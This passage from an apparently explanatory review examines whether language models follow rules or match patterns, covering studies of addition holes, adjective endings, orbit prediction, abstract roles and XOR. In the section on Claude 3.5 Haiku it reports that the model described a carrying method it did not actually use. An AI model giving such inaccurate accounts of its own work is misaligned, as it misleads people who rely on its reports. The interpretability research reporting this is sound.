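They apply the same test to similarity. Similar rocks make similar splashes, but the water doesn't compare the rocks. For the same reason, they argue that standard networks trained by back-propagation, the method also used to train language models, neither follow rules nor compute similarity. These networks don't store their past inputs, and activity flows through their weights. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs without the network comparing them.

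This argument would make "rules or patterns?" a bad question about language models, but it doesn't fully apply to them. Attention heads compare the current position with stored vectors for earlier positions and take more information from those that match better, which is partial matching, at least to items in the prompt. Hahn and Chater also concede that multiplying an input by a neuron's weights can measure similarity if all inputs have a standard length. Llama3-8B rescales its state to a roughly standard length before each feed-forward layer, so it is more reasonable to think of its neurons as containing stored patterns.

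A network can use a general procedure without following a rule. Nanda and colleagues' network adds numbers in a way that two trigonometric identities describe, but nobody has found a representation of those identities in it. As far as we know, its behaviour fits the identities without the network using them as rules. The model that completed patterns such as ABA is a better candidate for rule following, because it represents the role of the missing word, and changing that representation moves it towards a different answer.

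Even then, the process that reads the representation may only be rule-describable. Hahn and Chater make this point about production systems, programs that store and apply "if–then" rules. Such a program follows its stored rules but only conforms to modus ponens, the principle that "if p then q" and "p" together imply "q", because that principle is built into how the program runs and isn't represented in it.

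### Eight signs of an abstract rule

In *The case for rules in reasoning*, Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992) proposed eight criteria for deciding whether people use abstract rules. They concluded that people use several such rules, including modus ponens and the law of large numbers, by which large samples are more reliable than small ones. The criteria have fairly natural counterparts in language models.

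| Sign of rule use in people | What it could mean for a language model |
|---|---|
| They are as accurate with unfamiliar material as with familiar material | It subtracts rare numbers as well as common ones |
| They are as accurate with abstract material as with concrete material | It handles "if p then q" as well as "if it rains, the street gets wet" |
| Early in learning, they apply the rule to exceptions | Partway through training, it writes "goed" for "went" |
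| They do worse when a problem needs more rules | It does worse on 226 − 68, with two borrowings, than on 268 − 26, with none |
| One problem helps with the next if both need the same rule | A solved problem in the prompt helps with a different-looking one that needs the same rule |
| They mention the rule when they think aloud | Its written reasoning states the rule |
| Training on the abstract rule helps with specific problems | Training on the rule in symbols improves its answers to problems in words |
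| Training in another domain helps as much as training in the same one, if the rule is the same | Statistics problems about sport help it with medical statistics as much as medical problems do |

Hahn and Chater think that several of these signs can't, in general, distinguish the use of rules from the use of similarity. If solving one problem helps people solve the next, the two may share a rule, but people may also remember the first problem in an abstract form that resembles the second. The number of rules a problem requires can predict its difficulty, but so can particular models of similarity. Children's errors such as "goed" look like a rule applied too widely, but models that compare a verb with remembered verbs also produce such errors, and networks that neither apply rules nor make these comparisons may too.

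What people say about their thinking is useful evidence if it agrees with other measures, but people sometimes report rules they didn't follow. The same caution applies to a model's written reasoning.

Equal accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar material is a more demanding test, and people don't always pass it. Psychologists studied how well French speakers pick up spelling regularities that nobody teaches, such as never starting a word with a double consonant. After five years of exposure, participants still did worse on unfamiliar forms than on familiar ones, which suggests they had not learned a fully general rule.

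But failing the test doesn't show that someone has no rule. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule*, investigated whether remembered examples influence people even when they have a perfect rule for classifying new ones. In an earlier experiment, people who had such a rule were slower and made more mistakes with animals that were untypical of their category. A model might likewise have a rule for subtraction and still do better on problems it has often seen.

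The last two signs concern training. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that graduate training in psychology and medicine had large effects on how students reasoned about everyday problems, as we would expect if people can learn abstract rules and apply them elsewhere. However, transfer to new material isn't always evidence of a rule. In experiments on artificial grammars, people memorise strings of letters, then judge whether new strings, made from entirely different letters, follow the same grammar. They do somewhat better than chance. They may have learned the grammar, or they may notice that TPPK has the same arrangement as MSSX, which they remember.

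### Is a rule just a narrow kind of similarity?

A 2005 proposal treats rules as a special case of similarity, with no sharp boundary between the two. Under this proposal, a judgement follows a rule if it depends on only a few of an object's relevant properties, and uses overall similarity if most of them matter about equally. For example, deciding that something is red depends on one property, while deciding that it is a telephone depends on many.

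Suppose a new animal barks like a remembered dog but differs in size, colour and fur. If barking has a weight of 1 and the other properties have weights of 0, the match is perfect. If all four have weights of 0.25, the match is only 0.25. The weights can change gradually from the first set to the second, and in the middle neither "following a rule" nor "matching a pattern" fits. The proposal suits networks in one way, since training also changes their weights gradually.

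A defender of the older distinction replied with an example of two people judging strings of letters. Both have seen MSSX. One counts the changes needed to turn a new string into MSSX, and the other checks the new string against a grammar. Both accept MSSSX, so their answers don't show who is using which method. Then they see MSSSSSSX, which is four letters longer than MSSX. If the second person accepts it, the proposal classifies that person's procedure as a rule, though before this string it could equally have classified the same procedure as similarity. The proposal therefore treats evidence about a process as the definition of that process.

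Its proponent answered that more judgements allow a more accurate description. This is reasonable if only behaviour is available, but researchers can also examine a language model's computation, and a definition based only on the model's answers would ignore some of the best evidence. A definition could instead count the properties that matter inside the model, but their number still seems the wrong criterion, because "If all the lights are on, start" is a rule whether there are two lights or twenty.

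### Heuristics can be rules

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) argue in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* that intuition follows rules as much as deliberate reasoning does. They define a rule as a link of the form "if (cues) then (judgment)", which may hold only with some probability. Under this definition, a heuristic is a rule that ignores part of the information.

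A visual illusion shows how an immediate judgement can have the form of a rule. Flat dots look like hollows when their upper part is shaded and like bumps when their lower part is shaded, so they swap if you turn the page upside down. The visual system seems to assume that light comes from a single source above, which was a good assumption when the only lights were the sun and the moon.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argue that one rule can support both intuitive and deliberate judgement. People often favour a name they recognise without thinking about it, but they can also do so deliberately to choose stocks or predict tennis results. At Wimbledon, this strategy predicted winners at least as well as the official rankings did. Evans and Stanovich quote Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's argument among the criticisms of dual-process theories. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow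 thinking*, likewise objects to treating intuition and deliberation as mutually exclusive.

So a language model's speed is a poor guide to whether it is following a rule or matching a pattern. A model could apply a rule in a single forward pass, or write out a long piece of reasoning that imitates a remembered solution.

But Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's definition is much broader than Hahn and Chater's. It includes unconscious associations and methods that rely on remembered instances, so an exemplar memory counts as a rule. They say they mean rule following, as when someone gets up because the alarm has gone off, not the behaviour of a falling apple. They add that people can learn, forget and unlearn such rules. The illusion is an awkward example of this, because they describe its rule as hard-wired, and the illusion alone doesn't show that the brain represents the rule. Their argument does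 refute the idea that a shortcut can't be a rule, since take-the-best is a rule even by Hahn and Chater's narrower definition.

### Where does one neuron belong?

One neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. It seems abstract, because it responds to thousands of different subtractions regardless of most differences between them. If its match is strict, it belongs in the same category as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog".

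It is less clear whether the match is strict. The table compares two invented neurons, one that responds equally across the range and one that responds most strongly to 165.

| Result of the subtraction | Flat response | Peaked response | Peaked response with a cut-off at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 165 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 180 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 181 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

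The neuron with the flat response seems to follow a rule, while the one with the peaked response seems to partially match inputs to a typical value. Adding a cut-off makes their outputs identical, although the second neuron still matches by degree. Nikankin and colleagues' classification of the real neuron doesn't show which kind it is, because either kind could meet their overlap threshold.

It is also unclear whether the neuron contains a representation of a rule. Its condition is the pattern it detects, and its consequence is the vector it adds. This fits Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's "if–then" form and makes the neuron look like a stored rule in a production system. On Hahn and Chater's account of networks, however, its weights are just part of the machinery, like the built-in modus ponens. Removing the neuron can't settle this, because removing a cause also changes the behaviour of a system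 that rules only describe, just as the planets would leave their orbits if the sun disappeared.

A model may match patterns even if each of its neurons follows a rule. If every neuron had a strict condition, the model would still add the neurons' contributions together, so it could choose an answer that didn't meet all of the conditions.

### What the two accounts predict

Hahn and Chater doubt that rules or similarity alone could handle real problems, and they expect people to combine the two, as courts use both statutes and precedents. They also think no single test will distinguish rules from similarity in general, though several tests that agree could be persuasive. For language models, the two accounts make different predictions about new cases, mistakes and changes to what the model has stored.

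If a model subtracts by a rule, it should do as well on new problems as on familiar ones that need the same steps. If it relies on remembered problems, it should do worse as new problems become less similar to them. If it uses a bag of heuristics, its accuracy should depend on which partial rules cover a problem, and those rules could cover a new problem better than a familiar one.

The accounts conflict most sharply over problems that look like a familiar one but have a different answer. Suppose the bat-and-ball puzzle is changed so that the two still cost $1.10 together, but the bat costs $1 rather than $1 more than the ball. The ball then costs ten cents. A model that works out the answer should get this right, while a model that matches the question to the famous puzzle may give the original answer of five cents.

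A rule should also work outside the range of the training examples. In one kind of experiment, people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape. When the shape is larger than any they have seen before, someone who copies the nearest remembered case should repeat the longest press so far, but people can press for even longer. Hahn and Chater consider this strong evidence against an explanation based on similarity but not proof of a rule, since a network with one input unit and one output unit could learn to do the same.

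Irrelevant details should affect a model less if it follows a rule than if it matches patterns. Changing the names or objects in a subtraction word problem shouldn't affect a model that applies a rule to the numbers. It may well affect a model that compares whole problems, because shared details can make two problems look similar even if they need different calculations.

Following a rule and matching a pattern should also lead to different kinds of mistakes. Someone who has learned subtraction wrongly, and always takes the smaller digit from the larger, will answer 242 to 226 − 68 and make the same kind of mistake whenever a problem needs borrowing. Someone who misremembers the answer to one problem should make mistakes only on that problem and similar ones. The contrast isn't perfect, because a faulty prototype could also cause mistakes throughout a category.

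Finally, changing a stored rule should change the answers to every case the rule covers, including cases the model has never seen, but changing one remembered case should affect only that case and similar ones. The same difference should appear when someone tells a model in the prompt that a symbol now means "subtract, then add one". A model that can use this as a rule should apply it to any numbers it can subtract, whereas a model that depends on similar cases would need examples and should do best on numbers close to those in the examples.

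## What behaviour on unseen cases shows

A model can solve new problems without following a rule if they are similar enough to the problems it was trained on. Training a model on some problems and counting its correct answers on others is therefore not enough to show that it follows a rule.

Suppose researchers take the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, train a model on a random 70% and test it on the rest. Every test sum is new to the model, but a sum such as 50 + 50 has eight neighbours, in which each number differs by at most one. The chance that all eight are missing from the training data is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. Two of them, 49 + 51 and 51 + 49, have the same answer as 50 + 50. A model could therefore get a perfect score either by using column addition or by working out each answer from the sums around it.

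Accuracy on the training problems is even weaker evidence, because a model could have memorised the answers. To tell whether a model uses rules or similarity to those problems, researchers need unseen cases where the two would give different answers.

### A hole in the addition table

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, trained GPT-2 on all sums except the 441 in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, then tested it on those 441. The numbers from the missing sums still appeared elsewhere in training, as 47 did in 47 + 12. The same model had answered every test sum correctly after training on a random 70% of the sums, a smaller training set than this one.

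This time the model did well near the edges of the block and badly in the middle, leaving what Hu and colleagues call a "hole". Holes also appeared in addition modulo 113, base-9 addition and calculating a + 2b + 3. Accuracy also fell sharply in word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits.

When the researchers shrank the block of sums withheld from training to those with both numbers between 45 and 55, GPT-2 no longer made errors on the withheld sums. In this block, 50 + 50 is six steps from the nearest training sum, 44 + 50, compared with eleven steps in the larger block. This distance doesn't matter in column addition, so the model was probably using another method.

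Hu and colleagues call this "case-based reasoning", by which they mean only that the model's accuracy depends on having similar cases in the training data, not that the model looks up stored sums. A bag of heuristics could produce the same holes if many of its rules applied to small ranges of both numbers at once. The model should still have learned rules about the result alone, because the training data still had plenty of sums with results between 80 and 120, such as 20 + 75.

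The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the holes in the model's accuracy. For each sum, the researchers drew ten answers at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model that narrowly favoured the right answer would still have lost many points.

Writing out its working digit by digit changed which sums the model got wrong. Every pair of numbers in the forties lies inside the block, so the training data never had 4 + 4 in the tens column. The model still solved 42 + 43, presumably because it had seen 4 + 4 in the units column. It failed on 47 + 48, which needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. The model had never seen that step in either column, because nothing is carried into the units.

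Hu and colleagues conclude that written steps do not teach a model to reason by rules. But they define rule-based reasoning as needing only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can cover, and adding two digits and a possible carry takes at most 200 such facts. The model that wrote out its steps therefore seems closer to reasoning by rules than they conclude. It failed because leaving out the block removed some of these facts from its training data.

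The researchers also put the rule itself in the prompt, as a short program for adding long numbers, and trained models to quote each line as they carried it out. After training on only 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 got over 95% of 12-digit sums right. Most of its mistakes were slips in basic operations, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one. So a model that depends on neighbouring cases when it learns from examples may still be able to apply a rule stated in the prompt.

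These results are too old to show what current models can do. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even the largest models in the study, which also had holes, are several generations old. The experiment is still useful for judging other evidence. The small network that learned modular addition on circles was also tested on a random selection of sums, most of which had close neighbours in its training data. When Hu and colleagues trained a network in a similar way but removed certain sums from the training data, its accuracy on them rose late in training, as in grokking, but stayed far below its accuracy on the training sums. This suggests that whether a network learns a procedure like the one using circles depends on which cases it is trained on. The evidence for the circles themselves still holds, because it came from inside the network.

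### Invented adjectives

Unlike arithmetic, which has exact rules, much of language has only tendencies, and these can provide another way to distinguish using rules from relying on similarity. For example, English adjectives can be turned into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either, as in "sensitivity" and "sensitiveness".

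In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J chooses between the two endings. They picked GPT-J because its training text is public. They built two simpler models from the adjectives and nouns in that text. One infers rules, such as "adjectives in *-tive* take *-ity*", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores examples and picks the ending whose examples have the greatest total similarity to the new word, which makes it an exemplar memory in Hahn and Chater's grid.

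Each simpler model came in two versions. One counted word types, so that every distinct word counted once however common it was. The other counted word tokens, so that a word counted as many times as it occurred. (These tokens are occurrences of whole words, not the units of text that a language model processes.)

The researchers then made up 50 adjectives for each ending and checked that neither the adjectives nor their nouns appeared in the training text. The table shows the share of these words on which each simpler model agreed with GPT-J, averaged over 12 prompts.

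| Ending | Invented example | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | tegornable | .893 | .893 | .893 | .893 |
| *-ish* | friquish | .997 | .997 | .997 | .997 |
| *-ive* | cormasive | .658 | .662 | .622 | .688 |
| *-ous* | momogorous | .657 | .613 | .610 | .703 |

All four versions make the same predictions for the regular endings, so those endings can't show which version fits GPT-J best. For *-ous*, analogy over tokens fits significantly better than either set of rules. It also fits best for *-ive*, but its lead over the better set of rules is not significant.

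The results don't favour analogical models in general, since the version that counts types has the worst fit on both irregular endings. Random guessing between the two choices would agree with GPT-J about half the time, so an agreement of .703 leaves much of GPT-J's behaviour unexplained.

The models give different endings for the invented word "pepulative". The rule model gives *-ity*, based on its rule for *-tive*. Most similar words also take *-ity*. Among nouns formed from adjectives in *-lative*, 88 end in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*. But one very close neighbour, "manipulativeness", occurs 1,544 times in the training text, while "manipulativity" occurs 26 times. Analogy over tokens therefore gives *-ness*, and so does GPT-J.

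Hofmann and colleagues next considered a mixed theory, in which GPT-J uses rules for regular endings and analogy for the rest. They reasoned that if a rule produces "selfishness", it should not matter how often GPT-J has seen that word. They compared nouns that occurred at most ten times in the training text with nouns that occurred more than 100 times. GPT-J more strongly preferred the noun it had seen over the alternative when that noun was common. This was true for all ten endings tested, including *-ish* and *-less*, and for every prompt. The effect was larger for endings with more mixed usage, as theories of analogy predict.

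They conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule, but the evidence doesn't establish that. A memory of "selfishness" would raise that word's logit in addition to any contribution from a rule, and the memory would be stronger for a more common word. The frequency effect is good evidence that GPT-J uses remembered words even in regular cases, but it may also use a rule, just as remembered examples can influence people who have a perfect rule.

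### People count words, GPT-J counts occurrences

Earlier research concluded that people generalise over distinct words (types), so someone who hears one odd word a thousand times seems to treat it as a single example of how English works. GPT-J treats it more like a thousand examples.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers to choose nouns for the same invented adjectives, with 11 people judging each word. Analogy over types matched the majority choice best, on 76% of the *-ive* words and 64% of the *-ous* words. GPT-J matched it on 63% and 50%. GPT-4, though more capable than GPT-J, was less human-like, matching the majority on 44% and 40%, which is worse than chance.

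However, the majority is an unreliable standard here. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the speakers' agreement was 0.90 for *-ish* but only 0.10 for *-ive* and 0.05 for *-ous*, so another 11 people might easily have produced a different majority for many of the words. The speakers also all had university degrees, while much of GPT-J's training text came from the web, including informal discussions.

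A second comparison, which does not depend on these judgements, used 2,835 rare words. People tend to find a rare word such as "precancellation" familiar because they know its parts, and they rated the words with recognisable parts as more familiar than the others. GPT-J gave these words slightly lower probabilities, in line with their slightly lower frequency in its training text. Recognisable parts seem not to have raised the model's probabilities the way they raise familiarity for people.

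So GPT-J and people may both choose a noun by analogy with words stored in memory, yet choose differently for a new word because they weigh the stored words differently. Their shortcuts would then be similar in form, but only up to a point.

### Planets without Newton

Planets obey a physical law, which a network trained to predict their positions might or might not learn. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It read the planets' positions as tokens and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

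Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to much else:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task that would be easy for anyone who knew the law. They trained it a little further to predict forces, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

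The researchers then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force F varies with cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and does not depend on distance.

A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so nobody could work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. The masses don't change within a system, so a network that had learned the law could have used those two values to find the other forces. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

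They conclude that the network had "piecemeal heuristics" and applied a different law to each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that. The same network produced all the predictions, and each formula came from a different random sample of 1,000 of them. If the predictions were bad, a search for formulas would fit the errors in each sample and return a different formula each time.

The comparison model in this experiment received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the researchers recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. But the model contained no law and predicted each force from the two most similar cases in its training data. Using similar cases was enough to pass the test when similarity was measured in the right quantities, so the network may have failed because it lacked a good representation of those quantities.

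Vafa and colleagues' experiments with Othello show more clearly what a network learns instead. They trained networks to predict legal moves, as OthelloGPT does, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The networks often produced a board that was wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require a network to distinguish between boards that have the same ones.

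The networks had still learned something useful about the board. After training on games, a network of the type used in language models learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy. The same network without that training reached 75.4%.

The study also included a small test of three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces. In the example Vafa and colleagues print, the number is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun is about 728, and multiplying it by the number gives 0.0212. By Newton's law this product stays the same along the orbit, so at (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is about 657, the number should be 0.0000323. Most of the models'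 answers were poor, although the training data of all three certainly covered gravity. With only five solar systems and one kind of prompt, the test can't show whether the models were unable to use the law or just failed to recognise that it applied.

### Kepler's method or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the network's failure largely to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Tokens for neighbouring bins started out no more alike than tokens for distant ones, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its tokens had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends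 on distance.

Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as plain numbers and added some noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With a time step Δt short enough for the acceleration to change little, physics needs only two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

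The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

The networks' internal states differed in just this way:

| Positions available | How well the state gives the force (R²) | How well it gives the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
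|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

Fitting an ellipse is a general procedure for predicting the orbit of one planet around one sun, because it works for every such orbit. A network that uses it will still fail a test on forces, so the original failure doesn't by itself show that the network relied on piecemeal heuristics. Whether a procedure counts as general depends on the task it is supposed to cover.

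Liu and colleagues don't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, though. They did not repeat the test in which a network has to learn forces from a few examples. Their simulation was also simpler, because all the planets orbited the same sun and the force depended only on position. They also measured what information can be read from a network's state, which may not be the information the network uses.

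### Varying the training data

Liu and colleagues changed the form of the data and the number of past positions, while Li and Webb changed how varied the data were. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on the kind of pattern that large models complete using attention heads that label a word's role. Each prompt has one example followed by an unfinished line. In "iac ilege iac ks ixe", the example "iac ilege iac" has the pattern ABA, so the right continuation is "ks".

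To find out whether a network used an abstract role, they tried to swap it. They first averaged the network's internal state at the third word over 1,000 prompts with the pattern ABA, then over 1,000 prompts with the pattern ABB. Both sets contained the same words, so the difference between the averages should reflect the pattern and not any particular word. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the state at the third word in every layer:

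new state = old state − average for ABA + average for ABB

The words of the prompt stay the same. If the network relies on an abstract role stored at that position, it should now follow the ABB pattern and answer "ixe". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this happens.

| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
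| Share of words with a fixed role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 words | 5% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks with only 200 prompts failed completely on new prompts, so their flip rate is unsurprising. The experiment with fixed roles is more informative. In fully biased data, half of the words always play role A and the other half always play role B. If the third word is an A word, the pattern must be ABA, so the network needn't compare that word with the earlier ones.

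As the bias grew stronger, accuracy on new prompts with the same bias stayed near 100%, while the flip rate fell from 98% to almost nothing. So networks of the same design, with nearly the same accuracy on the familiar kind of data, had apparently learned different methods. When Li and Webb swapped the roles of the A and B words, the networks trained on fully biased data failed.

The flip rate in the bias experiment came from prompts with reversed roles, where the biased networks were already making mistakes, so the low flip rate and the low accuracy on those prompts are not entirely separate evidence. A network with a low flip rate could also represent roles in some other form that the swap doesn't affect.

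Biased training did not always produce a shortcut. With a large enough vocabulary, networks handled reversed roles even after fully biased training, perhaps because learning the role of each of thousands of words is harder than learning to compare three words.

The rise from 5% to 95% with ten patterns may not be due only to the number of patterns. The two original patterns have three items each, while the ten have five, as in ABCBA, and the extra length might itself favour abstract roles.

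The flip rate also depends on when it is measured. Li and Webb measured most flip rates when a network's accuracy first reached 95%. When they kept training the networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. The low rates therefore describe the method a network learns first, which it may later replace. Weight decay drove a similar change in the network that learned modular addition, but Li and Webb's networks changed without it.

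A much smaller network skipped the early stage. With a vocabulary of 50 words, its flip rate was 96% as soon as it became accurate, compared with 0% for the standard network. It took longer to become accurate, probably because it was too small for the statistical solution. As in modular addition, limited capacity seems to have favoured the general method.

The design of the network mattered little. Even a plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% when its data were varied enough.

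### One missing entry

Similarity could still explain the results of all these experiments if the network found some resemblance that the researchers overlooked. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, chose a task in which resemblance between the inputs provably leads to the wrong answer.

The task uses a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this operation XOR. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight entries define the rule. Gray hid one entry by ignoring the network's errors wherever that pattern occurred.

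Suppose the hidden entry is 000, for which the right output is 0. These are the seven others:

| Cells that differ from 000 | Patterns | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 |

The three patterns nearest to 000 all have the output 1, so a method that copies the output of the nearest patterns gets 000 wrong. A majority vote among the five nearest is also wrong, since three of them have the output 1, and so is a vote among all seven, since four of them do.

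A method could also count every pattern, with a weight that never increases with distance: w₁ for one difference, w₂ for two and w₃ for three. The support for 1 is then 3w₁ + w₃, and the support for 0 is 3w₂. Because w₁ is at least as large as w₂, the support for 0 can at best equal the support for 1. The same proof works for the other seven entries, because changing any one cell always changes the output.

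A network can still learn the hidden entry from its consequences. For example, if the cells are 1 0 0 0 1, the middle three should be 1 0 1 after one step, where the 0 comes from the hidden entry. After another step, the middle cell should be 0, because two of the three cells are 1. If the network wrongly gives 1 for the hidden entry, it gets 1 1 1 after the first step and then predicts 1 for the middle cell. Training penalises this second error because 101 is not the hidden pattern.

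Gray trained small two-layer networks to predict four steps in a row, feeding their own predictions back in. A run counted as a success if the network got at least 70% of the hidden cases right. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes on the six entries that no run had recovered, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The networks learned four of these entries in all ten runs, but the other two in only three and four runs respectively. Gray confirmed that two networks that had learned the hidden entry perfectly computed XOR.

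These successes refute the claim that such networks can only interpolate between similar inputs, but they don't show that a network recognised XOR from seven entries and filled in the eighth. In a related experiment with a wider rule, networks that predicted only one step did no better than a constant answer. They had plenty of visible entries to learn from, but no consequences of the hidden ones. A network seems to infer a missing entry from its later effects rather than by grasping a formula.

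Language models usually train on the correct earlier text rather than their own predictions, so they may lack this source of evidence. Gray therefore tested ordinary next-token training on a second task, in which networks had to identify two operations on whole numbers from their results. The training data contained 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. On the missing pair, the networks were right 42% of the time on average, ranging from 9% to 73% depending on which pair was missing. The best similarity-based method averaged 4%. Gray does not claim that large language models do the same when they learn from ordinary text.

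### Data, scale and task

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different tasks. Nearby sums have nearby answers, and similar adjectives tend to take the same ending, so a network can do well on either task by generalising from neighbours. This approach fails on XOR. Orbits can be predicted by two exact methods, and the one that doesn't calculate forces predicts positions better. The holes Hu and colleagues found are therefore compatible with Gray's successes, even though one paper concludes that these networks reason from cases and the other that they can go beyond them.

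The choice of training data can matter even when the task stays the same. GPT-2 added perfectly after training on a random 70% of sums but failed on part of the table after training on over 95%. In Gray's wider rule, which has 32 entries, all ten runs succeeded with 14 entries hidden and none did with 16 hidden. A small change in the training data can determine whether a network learns a rule, so we would learn little from an average score over many kinds of data.

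Scale has no consistent effect. Larger models still failed on some addition problems, GPT-4 behaved less like people than GPT-J did, and Li and Webb's smallest network was the quickest to rely on abstract roles once it was accurate. Vafa and colleagues' network was trained on 20 billion tokens and still did not represent positions well, while Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the input format. A larger network has more capacity to learn a general procedure, but also to store exceptions and memorised cases that make one unnecessary.

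None of these researchers removed chosen cases from the original training data of a large language model. Hu and colleagues removed sums only from the additional training they gave already trained models, and Hofmann and colleagues could search GPT-J's training text but not alter it. The experiments with the tightest control over the data all used small networks that learned a single task rather than thousands at once.

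## What changing the model's internal activity shows

Changing a model's internal activity may help researchers tell apart two methods that give the same answers. Addition is a good test of how far this helps, because researchers have published three descriptions of how language models do it. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that each follow a partial rule, Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix, and researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found two parallel pathways.

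### 36 + 59 by two pathways

The Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds two-digit numbers. The researchers built a simplified copy of the model instead of examining its neurons directly. In the copy, units called features imitate the feed-forward layers, but far fewer features than neurons are active at once. To find out what a feature does, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

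For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway handles only the last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

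The researchers call these pathways heuristics, and each uses only part of the information. Together, though, they give the exact sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. That means an error of less than about 5% for a sum near 100, but less than 0.0005% for a sum near a million, which is too precise for a rough estimate. The two pathways could therefore be a general procedure for adding two-digit numbers, but longer numbers would require an additional mechanism for the middle digits.

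When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. So a model's description of its method is poor evidence of how it got the answer, although it might carry the 1 when it writes out a sum digit by digit.

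The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where the model has to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ends at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

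The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9, but because a multiplication follows, they also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27. A memorised entry in a table of last digits can thus be quite general, because the model uses it wherever a calculation requires that addition.

### One neuron, two descriptions

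The three descriptions have more in common than their names suggest:

| | Heuristic neurons | Number helix | Two pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model studied | Llama3-8B | GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
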